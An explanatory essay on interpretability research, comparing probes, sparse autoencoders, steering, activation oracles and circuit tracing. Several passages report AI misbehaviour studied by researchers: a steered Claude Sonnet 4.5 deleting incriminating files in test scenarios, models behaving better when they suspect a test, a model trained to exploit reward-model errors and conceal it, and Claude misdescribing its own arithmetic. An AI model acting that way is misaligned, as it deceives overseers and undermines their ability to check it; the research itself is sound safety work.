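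Ambitious researchers rely on proxies too. An interpretable GPT-1 would be a rather distant proxy for later systems, since GPT-1 is far too weak to scheme. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies as an open problem for the whole field. The objection is therefore a good reason not to trust one result on one model, but it favours the ambitious position only if explanations carry over to new models better than methods do. Gao gives a plausible argument that they would. Evidence for this would have to come from explanations of one generation of models that correctly predicted what happened in the next.

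### Could full understanding come too late, or never?

Time matters to both camps. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that interpretability might succeed before models reach an overwhelming level of power, which implies that it could also succeed afterwards. Nanda has become pessimistic about succeeding at all. Rob Wiblin says in his introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". The DeepMind team is milder in its post, saying it can't rule out success with more time and investment.

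A commenter on Gao's post argued that full understanding is unattainable. If it means that one person can answer any question about a model, it is impossible, because models contain much of the detail of the world and nobody can hold all of that in mind. Giving the person unlimited time for each question doesn't solve this, because they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer, which brings back all the detail. A weaker goal is to find answers that are much more dependable than those of pragmatic methods. The commenter argued that backup heads and heads that work against the right answer make even this hard in practice, and no longer saw why it should be called ambitious.

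The argument is strong against the goal of complete understanding, but weaker against Gao's proposal, which is to keep improving on strict measures and doesn't require understanding a model completely. Someone who had explained most of a model, and knew which parts remained unexplained, could be in a much better position than someone with a steering vector that happened to work. The commenter liked most of the ambitious projects and suspected that the two sides disagreed little about what to do next.

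Some researchers also think that networks are easier to understand than the field had supposed. One is Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues, as a working hypothesis, that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons of the image model InceptionV1, and that most neurons can now be understood in models with up to trillions of parameters. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where they found individual neurons useful for detecting harmful text and steering models. If Cammarata is right, researchers could study a network directly without untangling it first.

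Another commenter responded to the concern that ambitious work would arrive too late, saying that powerful AI might be more than a few years away and that AI systems might do much of the research. On this view, a project is promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort and a great deal of AI labour, even if its present results look very limited. Anthropic's use of agents to search for components suggests that automation has become more plausible since then. But the same progress shortens the time available. Faster research helps the ambitious side only if understanding advances faster than the models change, and agents that can explain circuits can presumably also speed up pragmatic work.

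### Does judging by usefulness discard slow research?

The sharpest criticism in the comments on the DeepMind post targeted its method for choosing projects. The commenter thought that asking about impact, comparative advantage and payoff within ten years steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before working out their theories. The commenter also feared that a generation of safety researchers was learning to look for small improvements and would forget that anyone had hoped to solve the problem.

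Others disagreed. One replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that many people believe such improvements can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Another pointed out that curiosity had driven much of the AI research that created the risk. Nanda and colleagues defend curiosity-driven work as long as it is eventually tested, and they do not ask everyone else to stop reverse-engineering.

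This reply only partly succeeds, because two weeks is very short. The study of induction heads began with two-layer toy transformers, and it might have been hard to name a safety task for it in the first two weeks. A determined researcher could start again after each check, but the rule burdens work whose value appears late.

Comparisons with simple methods also make interpretability research harder to justify. Studying a model's internals usually takes more work than prompting it, so a method that only equals prompting looks like a failure, even if it has taught researchers something about the model that prompting couldn't. A team that counts only its results on tasks will drop such methods. Anthropic's decision to keep basic science alongside its short-term work is one way to limit this loss. A field can limit it further by having different teams pursue different approaches, which several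 commenters on Gao's post favoured.

### What would count against each position?

Gao's measures could provide evidence against the ambitious position. If researchers worked on small models for years and still scored zero on the strictest tests, full understanding would look unattainable for large ones. It would also be a bad sign if producing an interpretable GPT-1 made GPT-2 no easier to explain, because Gao's approach depends on lessons carrying over from one model to the next. But Gao sets no deadline, so a score of zero can always be read as room for improvement. A more decisive test would be to hide a harmful behaviour in a small model and give the model to a team that didn't know about the behaviour. If the team's explanation passed both of Gao's measures but missed the behaviour, high scores would not provide the assurance that makes full understanding worth pursuing.

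The pragmatic position holds that success on proxy tasks shows progress towards the real goal. That claim would be hard to defend if methods that did well on proxy tasks regularly failed without warning on the next generation of models. The aim of explaining suspicious acts could fail a similar test. Researchers can train some models to deceive and others to make honest mistakes, then check whether investigators who don't know which is which can tell them apart. If they can't, nobody should rely on their verdict about a real incident.

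Simple methods could also count against the pragmatic position. If prompting and reading the chain of thought matched probes and steering vectors on every safety task that mattered, interpretability researchers would have no comparative advantage in working with activations, and by the pragmatists' own rule they should do something else. If an ambitious method beat the simple ones on such tasks, the pragmatists would have to adopt it. Anthropic has also given itself something close to a deadline. By June 2028, eighteen months after Lindsey's update, the team's new research should have changed how somebody trains, monitors or investigates a model.

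## Which methods proved useful in practical tests?

Since early 2025, researchers have compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs), probes and steering vectors with simpler alternatives on practical tasks. Most tasks involve something the researchers have already named, such as harmful intent, but a few involve discovering something nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's secret goal. Probes are of little use for discovery because they need labelled examples, whereas SAEs might find things that their users would never have labelled.

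### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of SAEs on recognising users who want help with something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose this task partly because they thought SAEs might have an advantage. A probe can learn accidental patterns in its training examples that cause errors on unfamiliar text. If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, a probe restricted to a few of them should be less likely to learn such patterns.

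The team trained its probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Both sets included jailbreaks (instructions designed to get around a model's refusals), but those in the test set were new. The test set also contained harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

A plain linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, so it almost always scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one. The best single SAE feature could not separate the training examples. Probes that combined about 20 features separated them and did well on new prompts of the same kind. But they did worse than the plain probe on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to do better. The team suspected that the SAEs had been trained on too little real chat, so it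 trained them further on conversations, which closed only about half the gap.

### A hundred more datasets

SAEs might just be poorly suited to detecting harmful intent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They simulated a practitioner who uses whichever method does best on validation examples, and compared the test results with and without SAE probes among the options. This avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happens to do best on the test.

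With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having SAE probes available made the overall results slightly worse. The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one of the answers rare, or mislabelling up to half of the examples. In some of these conditions, SAE probes scored best in validation on up to 40 datasets, but the average test result did not improve. On eight datasets where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, logistic regression usually did better.

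One of these failures was easy to trace. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and one SAE feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences. It scored 0.64 on French translations of the same sentences because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used every token of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues attributed much of this apparent advantage to using more text. In their tests, such probes beat a plain probe that used only the last token on 19.6 per cent of datasets, but that share fell to 8.7 per cent once the plain probes could also use the whole text. When both kinds used only the last token, the SAE probes won on just 2.2 per cent of datasets.

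### Why can a plain probe beat SAE features?

One reason is that the concept a researcher cares about may not match any single feature. For example, a model might have one feature for danger and another for asking for instructions, and a plain probe might learn to add them and subtract 6.

| Text | Danger | Asking for instructions | Plain probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report about a bombing | 5 | 0 | −1 |
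| Question about baking bread | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| Request for bomb-making instructions | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The plain probe gives only the last text a positive score. A probe limited to the danger feature would rank the news report above the request for a bomb, and a probe limited to the other feature would rank the bread question above that request. A probe with both features would work, but only if the SAE had learned both. Harmful intent probably depends on many more than two features.

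SAEs also lose information. If ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of an activation h, a linear probe with weights w computes

w · h = w · ĥ + w · (h − ĥ)

A probe trained on the reconstruction has no access to the last term, the error h − ĥ. SAE training keeps this error small on average, but what remains may still matter for a particular question. Smith and colleagues found that, on the unfamiliar prompts, probes trained on reconstructions had an AUROC 0.048 lower than probes trained on the original activations. The gap was 0.039 with the SAEs they had trained further on chat data.

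Finally, a probe that uses only a few SAE features can still pick up accidental patterns, because the SAE learns features for those too. If harmless examples happen to contain more question marks, a question-mark feature will look very useful. Smith and colleagues could not tell which of these problems mattered most, and were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE would beat a plain probe on unfamiliar data. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against using SAEs for this job than against the idea that models contain interpretable features.

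### Detection and steering on 500 concepts

Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent. *AxBench*, from a group based mainly at Stanford, reached a similar conclusion in January 2025 and also tested steering.

The group took 500 concepts from lists of SAE features that language models had labelled. For each concept, another model wrote texts that expressed it, and the supervised methods learned from 144 labelled examples. The detection test included deliberately confusing texts, which used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, Gemma models answered ordinary instructions while researchers pushed them towards the concept. A language model then graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

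score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

This mean is zero if any of the three grades is zero, so a method can't succeed by making a model repeat the concept endlessly. The table gives results averaged over two layers in each of two models.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
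| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA trains small additional weight matrices, and ReFT-r1, the group's own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Prompting, the simplest method, was the best at steering. The linear probe was among the best at detection but the worst in the table at steering, which confirms that a direction can detect a concept well and still steer it poorly.

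The SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the group used labelled examples to choose the feature. Much of the problem was therefore finding the right feature, but someone with labelled examples could train a probe instead. A method that ignored the model's activations and counted words scored 0.914, so small differences between the top detection scores mean little. Not all top-down methods did well. Linear artificial tomography did about as badly as the SAEs, though *AxBench* formed its pairs at random instead of using the matched prompts that Zou and colleagues had used for honesty.

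The labels caused some of the poor steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the machine-written labels with tags that people had attached to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They steered with only the features that best matched a tag. On several of the sites, SAEs then did about as well as LoRA had done in *AxBench*, though still worse than prompting. This comparison favours SAEs because the researchers could pick concepts that had a good feature, while a developer who needs to control one particular behaviour cannot. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, and consider it more useful for checking what a feature means than for running a product.

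### Probes as cheap monitors

As of late 2026, a linear probe or a difference between averages is the best first choice for detecting a concept that researchers can illustrate with examples. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), a newer tool, language models that read activations, did no better than linear probes even after extra training on narrow tasks.

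Probes also need very little computation. Running the model already produces the activations. In Gemma 2 9B, each activation vector has 3,584 numbers, and a linear probe needs one multiplication for each, whereas the model performs billions of operations per token. Having a second language model read every conversation takes far more computation than a probe. The plain probe did better than Smith and colleagues expected, and they came to think that developers could already use probes to monitor advanced models for unsafe behaviour.

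Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that it had put probes into versions of Gemini used by the public to catch misuse. Its researchers found that existing kinds of probe that worked on short texts often failed on long ones.

Even a very accurate probe raises many false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a million conversations include 100 harmful ones, and a probe catches 95 of these while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the rest. It raises about 1,095 alarms, of which about 1,000 are false. A developer who blocked every flagged user would mostly be blocking innocent people. But the probe is still useful, because a more expensive model or a person could easily check the 1,095 flagged conversations instead of all million.

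### Steering a model that suspects a test

*AxBench* tested steering vectors on a task that prompting does better. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to address by prompting. To learn how a model would act in a real situation, a developer can tell it that the situation is real, but the model may not believe it. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

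Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment with 100 invented scenarios in which the model could do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Normally, the model did nothing wrong in any of them, but in over 80 per cent it said that the scenario looked like a test.

The researchers then collected 14 directions that might represent this suspicion. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The researchers noticed four of these ten because they had become more active on misalignment tests over the course of training. The remaining four of the 14 directions came from pairs of prompts, for example one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation. The researchers steered against one direction at a time, at every token.

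All 14 made the model mention testing less often. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8 to 9 per cent of the scenarios. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features with equal strength. This had smaller effects on how often the model mentioned testing and never led to misbehaviour, so the strength of the intervention alone doesn't explain the results.

The effect depended on the test. The table shows how often the models misbehaved.

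| Test | Sonnet 4.5, normal | Sonnet 4.5, steered | Older Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | 0% | 8–9% at most | About 11% |
| 50 research sabotage tasks | 0% | A few per cent at most | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that it was still at least as well behaved as its predecessor. Steering might also have changed the model's behaviour because the directions carry something about ethics, although the researchers' readings of them suggest otherwise, or because it impaired the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when models misbehave naturally.

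The researchers also checked whether suspicion mattered without steering. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, the activity of four of the SAE features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance, even when the model did not mention testing. The features therefore explain only a small part of why the model misbehaved in some responses and not others.

This is still one of the best examples of how an internal method can add to a safety assessment. Behavioural testing had found a rate of zero, and steering showed that this was partly a product of the test. Nanda and colleagues chose it as the motivating example for *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. But ten of the 14 directions came from an SAE, a tool closely associated with the ambitious programme, and suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature had one of the strongest effects in a second set of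 tests. So SAEs can help find directions to steer with, even though they did badly on *AxBench*, which specified the concept in advance.

Later models have made the problem more pressing. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

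### Finding what nobody was looking for

Smith and colleagues found that SAEs made poor probes but helped reveal a flaw in their data. They looked at which features best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, and one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected the data, which also helped the plain probe, since it would probably have learned the same false clue. Their comparison therefore slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

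Kantamneni and colleagues had similar experiences. In a dataset of human and AI writing, they found through a punctuation feature that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature repeatedly failed to match the labels, often because the labels were wrong. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for 25 per cent of them.

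In both cases, the researchers later reached the same conclusions with logistic regression, by looking at the texts it scored highest or those where it disagreed with the labels. An SAE was therefore not strictly necessary, but by then the researchers knew what to look for, and they might not have noticed the problems without the SAE.

Finding a goal that a model is hiding is harder than finding a flaw in a dataset. Researchers practice this in auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a secret and another group tries to uncover it. In the best-known game, in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which grade a model's answers during training, and not to admit this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

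Three of the teams found the hidden objective using SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data, failed. The game shows that people with enough access can uncover a hidden objective, and that SAE features can lead them towards it. But the successful teams had several advantages over the fourth, so it is hard to say how much of their success was due to interpretability. The organisers had also planted the objective, and one that arose by itself might leave fewer traces in the data.

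### Activation oracles

Someone still has to work out what an SAE feature means. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations directly, in ordinary language. The idea builds on work by Alexander Pan and colleagues in 2024, and *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) turned it into a general tool.

The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. A researcher writes a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", with placeholder tokens in front of it. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the activation to be explained, the oracle replaces h, after its second layer, with

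h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

This gives the added vector the same length as h, so the oracle can accept activations from different layers or the difference between two models' activations.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples. Some were questions about a system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the third kind, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations it was given. Examples of this kind can be made from any text without labels.

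The researchers tested the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma hinted at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, models followed hidden instructions, and the oracle identified these 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent. On two of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracles also matched or beat the best method that did not use the model's internals, which was to have the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is". The tests required the oracles to generalise, because they had never been trained on activations from models that kept secrets.

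An oracle can fail in ways that are hard to notice. Because it is a language model, it can produce a fluent, specific answer that the activations don't support. It can also give an answer too vague to disprove. A subtler problem is text inversion, in which the oracle roughly reconstructs the original text and answers from that. The answer may be correct, but it reveals nothing about the model's thinking that a reader couldn't have guessed from the text.

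Bauer and colleagues tried to reduce these problems with better training questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. With this and several smaller changes, the oracle's score on their new benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions initially made the oracle invent more details, because it made more specific claims. Further changes raised its score for avoiding invented details from 68.8 to 84.6 per cent.

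The researchers also found that they could make the oracle more reliable by having it answer fewer questions. On the secret-word test, an oracle reading a single token was right 46.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers sampled ten answers and accepted one only if at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3 per cent, but the oracle answered only 19.4 per cent of the questions.

Agreement does not remove errors that the oracle makes consistently. Oracles based on the model Qwen, for example, tended to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions. When asked about sycophancy, one was right only half the time, no better than guessing. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83, so the activations contained useful information that a researcher who read only the answers would have missed.

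### Natural language autoencoders

Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders in 2026. Like an SAE, this kind of autoencoder compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a piece of text. One language model, the verbaliser, writes a description of the activation. A second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone:

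text = V(h)

ĥ = R(text)

Training rewards the pair for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small. If the description leaves out something important, the second model will have difficulty rebuilding the activation, so nobody has to write correct descriptions for the verbaliser to imitate. The reconstruction error also measures quality without labels. Bauer and colleagues think training on reconstruction will eventually be a better way to train activation oracles than predicting nearby tokens.

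A description can contain false statements even when the error is small. Suppose an activation represents a French text about food, and the verbaliser writes "a French text about food by an angry author". If the second model ignores the last four words, the invented anger does not increase the error. The two models could also come to use some words in an unusual way that keeps the error small but misleads a human reader. The forum post *The pragmatic interpretability trap* also objects that nobody can trace part of an explanation back to the part of the activation that produced it. This matters most when people use the text to monitor a model, since a verbaliser might invent the kind of thought they are looking for.

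Monitors built on translated activations, like Anthropic's, can be useful even if some of their explanations are false, as long as someone checks their alarms. Using an explanation as evidence of what a model was planning requires much more care.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens translates activations into single tokens instead of sentences. Anthropic introduced it in the study that found a kind of workspace in Claude. An older method, the logit lens, converts a middle-layer activation into token scores as if it had come from the last layer. The Jacobian lens is meant to account for the changes that the later layers would normally make to the activation first.

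A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in the final activation changes when each number in a middle activation changes slightly. The researchers compute it at many positions in many texts and average the results to get one matrix for each layer:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(middle)

scores = U J h(middle)

The model uses the matrix U to turn its final vector into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the lens's reading of the activation.

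A model asked "What is the currency of the country where Mozart was born?" might first work out that the country is Austria and then answer "the euro". The word "Austria" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but a good lens would show it at a middle layer. Researchers test lenses by checking how reliably they reveal such intermediate steps.

The readings can be wrong because an average over many texts may not describe any particular text well. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contributed very noisy derivatives, which corrupted the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and learns how much weight to give it. In practice, the learned weights mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. They also filtered out meaningless tokens and adopted a more faithful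 way of computing derivatives, taken from another variant called the R-lens. The J++ lens revealed intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens.

Even an accurate lens reading leaves a lot to interpretation. If the lens shows "delete" and "evidence", the model might be planning to delete evidence, deciding not to, or noticing that someone else wants it to. A sentence from an oracle would distinguish these possibilities, but the distinction might be fabricated. The lens is less prone to fabrication because it applies a fixed matrix and does not write text.

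### Which methods lead on discovery?

Probes are ahead of other methods on detection, but no method has a similar lead on discovery. SAEs have helped researchers find flaws in datasets, a hidden objective and some of the directions behind evaluation awareness. Activation oracles did better than earlier internal methods at extracting secrets and are much easier to use. Natural language autoencoders don't need a question, which is an advantage when nobody knows what to ask. The J++ lens is better suited to following the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Researchers have tested these tools on different tasks, so the results don't support a single ranking.

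The simplest alternative to an oracle is to read the model's own written reasoning. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings a researcher can learn the same thing this way. They expect oracles to be most valuable when a model does much of its thinking without writing it down. On one task, explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, an oracle given the activations from the last 50 tokens scored 2.10 out of 5. This was higher than the score of a language model given the full text, but still low.

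Researchers can use the two kinds of method together. If an oracle's output suggests that a model is hiding something, they can collect examples of the suspected behaviour and train a probe on them, or suppress the corresponding direction and see whether the model acts differently. A suggestion that fails these checks may be false. If it passes, researchers can continue to monitor the concept with little compute.

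## How much has reverse-engineering explained?

The ambitious programme's own standard of success is how much of a model's computation researchers can explain, and practical tests don't settle whether it is succeeding by that standard. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* divides reverse-engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what the parts do and how they interact, and test the description. An explanation can fail at any of these steps, so researchers need several measures of success.

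### Error, completeness and faithfulness

Reconstruction errors are easier to compare across models when researchers divide them by how much the activations vary. If y is the real activation and ŷ the rebuilt one, with the average activation subtracted from both, this gives

error = average of ‖y − ŷ‖² / average of ‖y‖²

A perfect copy scores 0, and a copy that always guesses the average scores 1.

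Completeness is the share of the influences on a model's output that an explanation includes. An explanation is faithful if it describes the steps the model actually takes. A pocket calculator gives the same answers as a person who adds correctly, but it is a poor guide to how the person adds. Some researchers also call a circuit faithful if it reproduces the full model's performance on a task. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders warned against relying on scores based on this second definition.

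A small error can hide something important. Suppose a layer's output is (9.4, 3.4), where the first number represents the topic of a request and the second represents a reason to refuse it. An explanation rebuilds this as (9.4, 0). Its error is

3.4² / (9.4² + 3.4²) ≈ 0.116

so it accounts for 88 per cent of the activation. But if the later layers refuse whenever the second number is above 2, the real model refuses and the rebuilt one complies.

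Averages can also hide rare failures. In the earlier example, the model's prediction error is 3.0, or 5.0 without the activations that researchers want to explain. Suppose their explanation works perfectly except on one token in 10,000, where it adds 10 to the error. The average error rises only to 3.001, so the share of performance recovered is 1.999 / 2, or 99.95 per cent, even though that token could be the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

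### Circuit tracing

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described Anthropic's method for explaining why a model produced a particular token. It begins with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Instead of rebuilding the activation it reads, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the MLP's neurons. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. At the third layer, for example,

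a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is the residual stream, a₃ holds the strengths of the third layer's features, and JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero. The matrix D₁₃ determines what the first layer's features write to the third layer. As with an SAE, training reduces the reconstruction error while penalising active features.

Next, the researchers swapped the transcoder's features in for the MLPs to build a replacement model. They did this for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The table shows their largest transcoders.

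| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The replacement for the 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token only 50 per cent of the time. The test left out the easiest tokens, using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Still, small errors build up over the layers.

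To explain a single prompt, the researchers therefore make a local replacement model. They add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the rebuilt one, and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The model's output now matches the original exactly, but only because the researchers have added whatever was missing, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

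They then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is

A = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

If a "Dallas" feature has strength 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to "Texas". With attention fixed, a feature's total input is the sum of the arrows that enter it. No arrows enter an error node, so a researcher can't trace the computation back past one.

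Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. An algorithm removes the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. People then group related features by hand.

Finally, the researchers test the graph on the original model by suppressing or adding features and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answered "Austin", and the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and added California features, Claude answered "Sacramento".

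### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a good test because researchers can check what a feature does on every problem of a given kind. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran Claude on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. For 36 + 59, they describe two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, using features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

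The features that combine two digits work like entries in a memorised addition table, and there is a mathematical reason why the model needs such a step. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, f(x, y) = p(x) + q(y). It follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature that detected sums of 5 directly would need a positive input for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Because each digit contributes to the input separately, these two inputs have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. At least one of the latter would also be positive, so the feature would respond to a sum of 4 or 6 as well. The model therefore has to recognise particular pairs of digits first and combine them afterwards.

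The interventions mostly supported this account. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact. Claude then answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but Claude answered 91. The account therefore explains the separation between the paths but not everything that happens in them.

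The same digit feature also works outside arithmetic. It was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication depends on when the journal began. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

When asked how it got 95, Claude described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is not how it computed the sum. The researchers also made mistakes when they labelled features from ordinary text alone, such as taking the feature for 6 + 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues point out that such mistakes should be more common for concepts like refusal, where nobody can list every case.

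### How often did circuit tracing work?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In about half of the poems they examined, they found features showing that Claude represented a rhyming word before it began the line that would end with it. In the rest, Claude might not have planned ahead, or the transcoder might have lacked a feature for the planned word.

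Attention is the largest gap. The method fixes the attention patterns, so it can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally". It doesn't show the induction head, which attended to the earlier "Sally" because that word came after "Aunt". Researchers had understood this mechanism for years, so the newer method explains less of this example than the older one. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph showed Claude copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how Claude identified that option as correct.

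In one attempted jailbreak, someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores for how much of a graph its features explain. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than errors, so it gives partial credit. The replacement score counts only influence that they can trace back to the input tokens. One example graph from the 18-layer model scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With ordinary transcoders, which write to only one layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

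However, a more complete graph can be less faithful. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven steps in which similar features activated one another. Cross-layer transcoders collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but if the real model uses the chain, the graph misrepresents how the model works.

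The tests of faithfulness gave mixed results. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much removing the first feature affected the second. The same change had fairly similar effects in the local replacement model and the original model one layer later, but the differences grew substantially over further layers. The interventions in the case studies were also coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

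Lindsey and colleagues conclude that circuit tracing can expose a problem when it works, but that finding nothing is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Training models to have simple circuits

One response to these difficulties is to train a model that is easier to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

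They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well when they froze everything else at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

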